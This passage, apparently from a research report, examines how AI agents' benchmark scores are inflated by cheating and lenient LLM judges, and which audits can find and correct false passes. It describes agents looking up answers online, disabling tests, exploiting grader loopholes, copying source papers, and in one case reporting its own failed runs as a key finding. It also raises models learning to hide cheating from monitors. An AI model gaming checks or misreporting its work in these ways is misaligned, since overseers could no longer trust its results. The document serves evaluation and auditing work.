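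In risk assessment, a score that is too low is often the more dangerous error. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave the shortest of the three time horizons. This rule protects readers from exaggerated claims of progress, but it could make a model look safer than it is if the model could have done the same tasks without cheating.

Anthropic uses some tests in its system cards to rule out dangerous capabilities when a model scores low enough. On one set of AI research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the company's "AI R&D-4" level, at which a model could fully replace a junior researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 and its predecessor scored 0.604, both so close to the threshold that a few grading errors could have changed the result. Anthropic then looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6 in their own work and found that it had failed many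 tasks a junior researcher would have found straightforward. The company judged that the model had not reached AI R&D-4.

In the same system card, Anthropic declared Cybench saturated. Opus 4.6 had solved the puzzles in 93% of single attempts, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5, and had solved every puzzle at least once in 30 attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues criticise the saturation claim for lacking an audit for cheating.

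The system card partly supports this criticism. Its cybersecurity section says that Anthropic monitored the runs for refusals, but it mentions no check for cheating. It lists a code editor and a terminal among the agent's tools and does not specify whether the terminal had internet access. With access, the agent could have used the terminal to download a solution. In NIST's account of CAISI's tests, GPT-5 used a command-line program to fetch an answer from an online guide. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the Anthropic models it tested, all of which were older than Opus 4.6.

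Missing disclosure does not show that Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's runs. In Dreadnode's test, which provided web search, the model passed 20 of 23 medium-difficulty puzzles when given no instructions about cheating, 15 of them without cheating. Under the strict instructions it passed 18, 17 of them without cheating. These clean pass rates of 65% and 74% are well below Anthropic's 93%, but Dreadnode gave the model one attempt per puzzle and at most 30 minutes, and Anthropic's set included easier and harder puzzles. Cheating could more easily inflate the 100% figure for 30 attempts than the 93%. An agent that could never solve a puzzle honestly but found the answer by cheating in one attempt out of ten would have about a 96% chance of passing at least once in 30 attempts.

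A model's reported score can also change between documents. The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists Opus 4.6 at 100% for single attempts and Opus 4.5 at 89%, according to hugobowne's summary. That card uses 35 puzzles, while Anthropic originally ran 37. Dropping two puzzles that Opus 4.5 always failed would raise its score from 79% to only about 84%, so the smaller set doesn't seem to explain the whole change. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 14 points on the first card and 11 on the second. Someone who took the older model's score from the first card and the newer model's from the second would report a gain of 21 points.

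If some of the passes came from cheating, Anthropic declared Cybench saturated when the benchmark could still have distinguished between models. The inflated score would probably not have made Anthropic less careful. Its policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, and the company added safeguards for Opus 4.6 after considering internal tests and reports of real attacks as well as benchmarks.

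### When a judge supplies the training reward

In all of these cases, the inflation enters after training, but it can also enter during training. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined. An LLM judge can supply the reward there, since it can assess almost any task, but the agent then learns from the judge's mistakes too.

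Xue and colleagues suggest using WebJudge to train agents. In the simplest method they mention, the developer collects many runs, keeps those that WebJudge passes and trains the agent to imitate them. On Lù and colleagues' collection of runs, WebJudge had a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. At those rates, between 18% and 26% of the runs the agent learned from would be failures.

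Training an agent on the runs that a judge passes could raise its score without any gain in ability. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks that it cannot do, claiming success in half of the runs and admitting difficulty in the other half. The judge passes 50% of the runs that claim success and 20% of the others, so 35 runs pass, and 25 of those claim success. If the agent learns to imitate those 35 runs exactly, it will claim success in about 71% of its next attempts, and its pass rate will rise from 35% to 41%. A second round of training raises the pass rate to 46%, although the agent still can't do any of the tasks.

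WebJudge is partly protected from this problem because it does not read the agent's final answer. Training could still reward other failures that WebJudge tends to miss. For example, Operator's most common mistake on Online-Mind2Web was to apply the wrong filter or sorting option, and a page of search results with one wrong filter can look much like the right page. The danger is greatest if a developer trains an agent on WebJudge's verdicts and then reports an Online-Mind2Web score from the same judge. Having people grade a sample of runs from before and after training would show whether the judge's false positive rate had risen.

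Training may also teach a model to hide its cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would count as honest success, so estimated time horizons would be too long even under METR's standard rule.

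## Which audits of completed runs find false passes, and can a score be corrected?

Audits can find false passes long after a test ends if the tester kept the trajectories. Some audits search each trajectory for cheating, and others grade the same runs again to expose a weak judge. A tester can then correct the score by checking a random sample of the agent's runs by hand. Reusing a grader's error rates from an older agent takes less work but is risky. When Li (2026) tried this with coding agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the error in comparisons between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

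### Reading trajectories for cheating

CAISI had tested too many models for its staff to read every trajectory, so it built a tool to search them, which it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models each receive the trajectory, the original grade, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model reports any cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every case in which cheating had produced a pass.

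| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the server without using the intended security hole | 4.8% |

NIST presents these figures as lower bounds because the tool can miss cases. They also average over models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI examined one run per task by each of five models. All five cases of disabled checks or code written to suit the tests came from o4-mini, so the rate was 1% for that model and zero for the other four.

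The high figure for CVE-Bench depends heavily on a few of its 15 tasks, where several models found the same loophole. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It sent the server an endless stream of random data instead, and the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so the run passed.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, all the models tried to guess answers on Cybench, but none succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore advise auditors to count cheating separately for passed and failed runs before drawing conclusions about a score.

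Rare cheating is easy to miss in a small sample. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 random trajectories has a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous automatic reviewers, which might flag every internet search, and having people remove the false alarms. Giving the automatic reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on security puzzles, where they had often mistaken legitimate solutions for shortcuts.

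CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI later contributed to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators. That paper sets out a general procedure for such reviews, from preparing the records to validating the automatic reviewer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also describes a pipeline that starts with deciding what the review is for. In its example, reviewers read agents' attempts at Cybench's 40 puzzles to check whether the evaluation had worked as intended.

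Audits of completed runs can also find false fails. Kirgis and colleagues read trajectories from the airline portion of τ-bench, focusing on tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a reference answer that contradicted the airline's written policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of this rise is a selection effect, because the researchers looked for faults where agents were failing.

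A language model that reviews trajectories may be as unreliable as the judge it is checking. Kirgis and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing a long task. That is plausible, but reviewers can still miss things in long transcripts. Dreadnode's first judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

### From a shortcut to an undeserved score

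A count of cheating runs does not show how much the cheating raised the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, try to measure this with an audit called HackDetect. It starts by establishing what ability a task should test, what the agent may use and what should stay hidden. A filter then selects suspicious events, such as a search or the opening of a private file, and an LLM judge works through three steps for each one:

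1. Exposure: the judge decides whether the benchmark put an answer, or control over the score, within the agent's reach.
2. Use: it looks for evidence that the agent took advantage of this.
3. Credit: it checks whether the grader rewarded the result.

A program then confirms that every event, file and line the judge cited exists in the record. HackDetect normally marks a score as misleading only if the evidence supports all three steps. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, the score stands. The exception is when a grader gives credit to an empty or invalid submission, which makes the score misleading even if the agent did nothing wrong.

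One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation work, was to design an efficient sorting procedure. The task description mentioned a published solution that uses 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution, showed no sign of searching for its own, and received full marks. The agent may not have broken a rule, but its score is not evidence that it can discover such a procedure.

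Where a suitable comparison exists, Shao and colleagues calculate a gap between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

They could do this in five cases.

| Case | Shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, scoring | The agent exploited a loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | Feedback during the task gave away the target | 0.835 |
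| Causal discovery test | The order of the variables revealed which caused which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent copied from the paper behind the question | 0.447 |

These gaps don't estimate average inflation, because they can be measured only after someone has found a shortcut that worked and obtained a score without it. The five cases therefore include only successful shortcuts. EdgeBench's developers found theirs while building the benchmark, and Shao and colleagues constructed the causal discovery test themselves. The effect on a benchmark's average also depends on the share of runs that use the shortcut. If 5% of runs gain 0.6 each, the average rises by only 0.03, or three percentage points.

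On Frontier Science, runs whose answers closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the remaining runs scored 0.403. The paper reporting this gap of 0.447 describes it as the effect of removing access to the answer, but it could also reflect other differences between runs that found the source and runs that didn't.

HackDetect examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and marked 431 scores as misleading, or 18%. Of these, 331 came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research questions. The rate for all other runs was 5.3%, but even that is not a general estimate, because the runs from five of the benchmarks had looked suspicious before the audit.

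GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 passed 494 of their 960 Frontier Science runs, a success rate of 51%. If none of the 331 marked passes counted, the rate would be 17%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the models might have answered some of those questions without the source.

HackDetect's judge also makes mistakes. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it found 29 of the 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine ones. The other three answers came from memory and fell outside the definition. The judge matched all 21 human labels on runs from another benchmark, but these are small checks for an audit of more than 2,000 runs. Its settings and the amount of human review varied between benchmarks.

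### Comparing auditors with each other

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to train a small language model. Its organisers publish rulings on whether each run cheated by training on test questions or using a forbidden model, which makes a stronger check possible. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared those rulings with the results of its own automatic audit, which had no access to them. The audit extracts quotations from the agent's record, asks a language model three times whether an action broke a stated rule, and takes the majority answer.

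The system flagged 10 of the 11 runs that PostTrainBench's auditors had ruled cheating. It missed the other run because the harness did not log the script that prepared the training data, and neither a person nor a model can find an unlogged action by reading the trajectory.

The system also flagged 13 other runs, bringing its total to 23 out of 91. By the auditors' rulings, fewer than half of its flags were correct. However, Shi and colleagues count more kinds of behaviour as cheating than the auditors did, such as repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting the luckiest result, so some of the 13 may be real misconduct that the auditors weren't looking for. Agreement on 11 known cases also doesn't show how much cheating both audits missed.

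An auditor who also checks runs that the judge did not flag can find violations the judge missed. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their permitted limits when they are under pressure to reach a goal. An expert reviewed 100 runs that had failed an automatic check, half of which the judge had flagged as violations. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, the expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the 50 unflagged runs.

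The sample had a much higher share of flagged runs than the full set, so the researchers had to weight the results. Without weighting, the judge appears to have wrongly flagged 14 of 64 acceptable runs, or 22%. The weighted rate was 9.5%, which implies that the judge flagged about 27% of the full set. The 50 unflagged runs in the sample contained no violations, but a sample that size would have about an 8% chance of including none even if 5% of all unflagged runs contained one.

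### Grading the same run with different commentary

An auditor can also test the judge directly by having it grade runs that people have already labelled as failures. The judge grades each run with the agent's commentary intact, with it removed, and with it replaced by a version that claims success. *Gaming the Judge* used this approach on a large scale, but an auditor can apply it to one judge in an afternoon.

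As a control, the auditor should grade the unaltered runs twice, because some judges change their verdicts at random. The auditor should also include successful runs as a control, because removing the commentary may make the judge reject good work, as happened with o4-mini.

For example, suppose a judge grades 100 failed runs with the original commentary and again with claims of success. Twelve verdicts change from fail to pass and three change from pass to fail. The false positive rate therefore rises by nine percentage points. If the wording had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The wording therefore probably caused the difference.

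Li randomly showed or hid the agent's final message and found no detectable effect on how often judges marked failed runs as passes. This is compatible with *Gaming the Judge*, because the researchers there inserted invented progress throughout the run, while Li used messages that agents had really written. A judge that can check the work directly may also rely little on a closing message.

A judge that passes the test may still make many other mistakes. The test measures only how much the agent's words affect the verdict, so it cannot detect problems such as a weak programmed check or a screenshot that the judge misreads every time.

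### Correcting a score with a random sample

None of these audits gives a corrected score by itself. The simplest way to get one is to check some of the passes by hand. Suppose an agent makes 400 runs and the grader passes 200, for a success rate of 50%. A reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen passes and finds that eight (16%) are false. If the same share of all 200 passes is false, then 32 are false. That leaves 168 successes in 400 runs, or 42%.

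Because the sample is small, the true share of false passes could be between about 8% and 28% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the corrected success rate between about 36% and 46%. The published 50% is too high, but the reviewer can't yet say by exactly how much. Checking about 100 of the 200 passes would roughly halve the range, and checking all of them would give the exact number.

The 42% leaves out successful runs that the grader marked as fails. Suppose the reviewer also checks 50 of the 200 fails and finds three successes, or 6%. This suggests 12 more successes among the fails, for a total of 180 and a corrected rate of 45%. The range is now roughly 39% to 51%, which includes the original 50%. The reviewer can be confident that the grader passed some unsuccessful runs, but not that the overall score was too high.

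To estimate how often agents cheat, an auditor must choose the runs to check at random. If a reviewer picks the 50 most suspicious passes, the share that are false will overstate the share among the rest. A targeted search is still better for discovering how agents cheat. An auditor can combine the two methods, as in *ScopeBench*, by checking extra suspicious runs and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

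### Correcting a score with the grader's error rates

The second method uses the grader's recall s and false positive rate f. The earlier formula for the published rate, q = s·p + f·(1 − p), can be solved for the true rate p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives in this way for LLM judges. For the booking agent in the first section, q was 0.48, f was 0.2 and s was 0.9, so the estimate is 0.28 / 0.7, or 40%, which is the true rate.

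In practice, a tester has to estimate s and f from runs that people have checked, so both are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of runs the grader marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful runs people have checked. The three bracketed terms are the uncertainty in q, f and s. Dividing by (s − f)² makes the result much less certain when the grader is poor.

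Suppose a tester estimates s and f from the 100 booking runs in the first section, of which 60 failed and 40 succeeded. The grader then marks 400 new runs and passes 48%. The corrected rate is 40%, with a 95% range of about 28% to 52%. Even with unlimited new runs, the range would only narrow to about 30% to 50%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of s and f.

That is no better than ignoring the grader, since the 100 checked runs alone give a success rate of 40% with almost the same range. A tester with unlimited graded runs can do better with prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler also considers. This method starts with the success rate people found in the checked runs, then adjusts it up or down according to whether the grader passed a larger or smaller share of the full set than of the checked sample. With the best weighting of the adjustment, the 100 checks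 would give an estimate as precise as about 189 checks without the grader, and the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

According to Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a different advantage in that it remains valid even if the checked runs contain a different share of successes from the new ones, as long as s and f are the same. The share of false passes in a random sample doesn't carry over in this way. It was 16% in the earlier example, but it would be higher for an agent that fails more often, even with the same grader. Lee and colleagues also suggest checking a few successful and a few failed runs first, then concentrating the remaining checks on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For the booking grader, that would be failed runs.

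Several other studies from 2026 use this correction or compare it with others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a language model that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper have made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, so its false positive rate was 3.2%. If the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gives a negative rate, which the paper sets to zero.

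*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares the estimate with other methods and notes that it requires s to be greater than f. Even when it is, a poor judge can make the estimate useless. Fiedler found an s − f of 0.09 for one model's answers, and at that value an error of one percentage point in q would change the corrected rate by 11 points.

The same method can correct an audit. HackDetect marked 67% of the passing Frontier Science runs as misleading. If the 50 hand-labelled runs within its definition are representative, its recall was 76% and its false positive rate was 17%. The corrected share of misleading passes would then be about 84%, with a 95% range of about 63% to 100%. The audit therefore probably missed some copied answers, but 50 labels are too few to determine how many.

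### Error rates from an older agent

A tester can reuse the s and f measured for last year's agent on this year's only if the grader makes mistakes on both agents' runs at the same rates. In one of the earlier invented examples, s was 0.9 in both years, but f rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The true rate rose from 30% to 42% and the published rate from 41% to 55%.

Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 50%, which makes the gain 20 points instead of the true 12. The correction increases the error in the published comparison from about two points to about eight.

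Li shows why this happens. Let δ be the amount by which the changes in s and f alter the new agent's published rate:

δ = (change in s)·p + (change in f)·(1 − p)

Here p is the new agent's true rate, and s and f are the old values. Correcting with the old error rates overstates p by δ / (s − f). In the example, δ is about 5.8 points and s − f is 0.7, so the overstatement is about 8.3 points. The published comparison also contains δ, but the grader's tendency to shrink real gains offsets some of it. The correction removes that shrinkage and enlarges δ. When two agents are close in ability, there is little shrinkage to remove, so the correction can easily add more error than it removes.

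To measure the effect, Li formed 20 pairs of successive versions from 35 public sets of results for mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding harness, run with different models and settings. Three LLM judges assessed the agents' repairs for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the benchmark's tests supplied the reference grades. Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase may come from small samples, because dividing by s − f also enlarges random errors.

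The judges' errors changed detectably between versions in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone would have supported the conclusion that the new version was better, but the test results did not. The judges passed a larger share of failed repairs when the agent was more capable. Li found the same pattern in a later check of eight versions of another coding harness, OpenHands.

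Errors in the reference grades weaken this result somewhat. SWE-bench Verified's tests reject some correct repairs, and a strong agent probably writes more of these than a weak one. A judge that correctly accepted them would appear to make more false passes on the strong agent's work. Li notes that humans have not yet independently reviewed the repairs.

Error rates also change with the tasks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies the correction to groups of easy items, using error rates from a full set that includes harder ones. The correction overshot, which the paper attributes to the difference in difficulty rather than to chance. In *ScopeBench*, the judge wrongly flagged 35% of acceptable runs in an existing dataset but 9.5% of acceptable runs in the benchmark itself. Correcting the benchmark's results with the 35% figure would have removed far too many violations.

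Some testers regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled runs to check that the judge's verdicts have not changed. Because those runs stay the same, this check cannot reveal that a new agent makes mistakes the judge is worse at recognising.

Li therefore recommends a paired audit, in which people check the current runs of both versions on the same tasks. LLM verdicts can add only a little information to such an audit. With 80 hand-checked tasks, the verdicts made the range for the difference between versions only 5% narrower, about as much as checking nine more tasks would. The benefit is small because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.7 and the judge's errors on them are unrelated, the benefit is only 30% of what it would be for a single score.

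### Choosing an audit

The methods differ in what they can find and what they cost, and a careful tester will usually need more than one.

| Audit | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check a random sample | Any error that the record shows, and its approximate rate | Most rare cheating | Expert time for each run |
| Language models read every trajectory | Known kinds of cheating, even if rare | Unfamiliar tricks and unlogged actions | Three model reviews per run at CAISI, plus human checks |
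| HackDetect | Shortcuts that earned credit | 9 of 38 copied answers in one check | A full record of each run, and a comparison score to calculate G |
| Open-Endedness Bench | Actions that break a stated rule | Actions missing from the record | A median of 652 model calls per run |
| Regrading with altered commentary | A judge's dependence on the agent's words | Faulty tests and other judge errors | A few extra verdicts per run, and human labels |
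| Stricter tests on finished work | Wrong solutions that passed | Correct solutions that the agent copied | About $5 per task for SWE-bench Verified, plus human checks |
| Correction with s and f | The average error in a score | Which runs were wrong | Hand-checked runs from the same agent and tasks |

A tester with a small budget would probably learn most by checking 50 randomly chosen passes. If nearly all are genuine, the published score is unlikely to be far too high. If many are false, the tester will have seen why, which helps in choosing the next audit.

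### Publishing the evidence with the score

Readers can judge a score, corrected or not, only if the developer explains how it checked the runs. Poolside, whose precautions against cheating are described in the previous section, explains its checks in unusual detail in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. It also reported the average of four runs per benchmark and offered its repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

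An appendix lists Poolside's changes to individual tasks. One Terminal-Bench test, for example, rejected valid solutions that left a second file in the directory, and Poolside relaxed it. Such repairs make the grading fairer but can also raise the score. Most of the competitors' figures came from their own announcements, so the comparison may favour Poolside in some ways and its competitors in others. The section on cheating doesn't give the number of runs that Poolside's judge flagged or the judge's error rates, so readers can't check the conclusion that no significant cheating occurred.

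In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe the manual review of the benchmark and what it removed, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, the precautions against leaked solutions, and the remaining uncertainty. The developer would also publish a score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

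SWE-bench Pro shows why the second score matters. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but in July 2026 it audited the public tasks, judged about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then, according to Ganhotra, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading agent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes might come from lenient tests, remembered solutions or faults that didn't affect the result. OpenAI did not publish which tasks it judged broken, so outsiders cannot calculate a score for the sound ones.

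Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no details of the tasks or how it had checked them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4.6-point gain is real.

Most of the audits in this section also need trajectories, which developers often don't publish. Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release them. After users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's version history, they could use the published SWE-bench runs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

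Developers have some good reasons for keeping trajectories private. Trajectories can contain trade secrets, personal information, and solutions that later models might learn from. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests releasing trajectories for a representative subset of tasks, which would keep the other tasks secret for future tests. A developer that cannot release any trajectories could still describe its test settings and how it looked for cheating.

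Even honest testers can benefit from seeing each other's records. CAISI learned from trajectories posted by other evaluators that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which setting to use.

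## Do measures that are harder to inflate show the same progress?

Measures that are harder to inflate also show rapid progress, but they disagree about how useful agents are and which agent is best. On the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models could do any of Epoch AI's own tasks to the standard the research group expects of its employees.

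### Two readings of faulty benchmarks

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who worked with Zhu and colleagues on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, argues that faulty benchmarks misrepresent what agents can do. In a November 2025 talk, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Kang noted that the program that returned empty responses on τ-bench also outscored OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and that every leading developer had used the benchmark. Sakana AI, which had claimed superhuman performance, produced the incorrect kernels that passed KernelBench. Kang warns that such scores are starting to affect policy.

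The essay *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's time horizons, which for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating. In a comment published by Transformer, its author wrote that "the proper update is zero", meaning that the graph should not change anyone's view of AI.

Kang's evidence shows that many scores were wrong when researchers checked them, and that correcting them reordered leaderboards. It does not compare scoring errors for older agents with those for newer agents, so it cannot show whether progress was overstated. Kang also recommends repairing benchmarks rather than abandoning them.

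The other reading is that the errors are real but measures that do not share them confirm the trend. METR's *Research Update* (2025) raises a version of this possibility, in which agents are improving just as fast at goals that tests cannot check, though from a lower starting point. METR had no trend data for those goals at the time.

### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance work. According to The Decoder, the test's 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth a combined $144,000. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare each agent's result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

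The first five figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last comes from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2. The last column assumes that each agent attempted all 240 projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
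| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Lenient grading could hardly explain this rise. At launch, the evaluators passed 2.5% of the best agent's projects, so they cannot have passed much more than 2.5% of its failures. If Fable 5.2 were no better than that agent, evaluators would have to pass about 40% of Fable 5.2's failures, even though they compare each project with a professional's version. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but even if evaluators passed 10% of Fable 5.2's failures, its true success rate would still be at least 35%.

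How much the models themselves improved is less certain. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stronger harnesses than earlier models had, so part of the rise came from better software around the model. The increase from 15.8% to 41.3% also compares figures from two different testers. Anthropic's table avoids this second problem. In it, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%.

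The pass mark also affects the shape of the trend. An agent gets no credit for work even slightly worse than the professional's. If agents' work improved steadily, the automation rate would stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly as many projects reached the pass mark. The jump in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that underlying progress accelerated.

At 41.3%, the best agent still did worse than a professional on more than half of the projects, and a client would need someone to check the work to find out which ones.

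### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

Software projects have both automatic tests and human reviewers, so researchers can grade the same work both ways. In August 2025, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 runs and found that none had produced code the project could merge (add to its official version) without substantial further work.

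Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those four did not do its main job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. Code that nobody would merge as it stands can therefore still save time. Zero acceptances in four cases is also compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about half.

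In the larger study, from March 2026, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR scaled the agents' results to allow for this strictness. Without the adjustment, the average gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions would have been 35 points instead of 24.

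The results were better than in 2025 partly because the work was easier. The reference fixes in METR's new sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four runs that passed in the earlier study.

This study does support METR's suggestion that agents were also improving at goals the tests cannot check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, a rise of roughly 28 percentage points a year across the five models. The share that maintainers would accept rose by about 18 points a year, which is 9.6 points slower. Among the later Claude models, more of the progress came from better code quality. The 9.6-point difference is uncertain, because it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models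 that led the field at release.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark whose standard is whether maintainers would accept the code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote blocking criteria that a solution must meet to score anything, and a weighted rubric then determines its score. Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

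Scores differ much more between models on version 2.0, the stricter version, than on version 1.1. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on version 1.1 (54.6% and 44.2%) to 28 points on version 2.0 (45.5% and 17.7%). The ranking of the eight models changed less, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between the two versions. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter criteria may explain only part of the wider gap.

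Maintainers set FrontierCode's criteria in advance but do not review every solution, so grading errors are still possible. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate 81% lower, in relative terms, than SWE-bench Pro's. Epoch AI's outside review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, found too little information to judge that version's quality. FrontierCode first appeared in June 2026, so its results cover too short a period to confirm a trend over several years.

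### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Hong tested both models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

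One reason is that an index can give the same total to models with different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the earlier GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. One model could clearly outperform another on a job that needs mainly one of these skills even if every benchmark score were correct, so the 17-point difference is not an estimate of grading errors.

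Other tests of professional work produce different rankings. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weak results in software engineering. The October round of Epoch AI's test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few tasks can change an average considerably.

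In that round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric's requirements, but that Epoch AI would still have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that read only the report could easily have accepted this finding.

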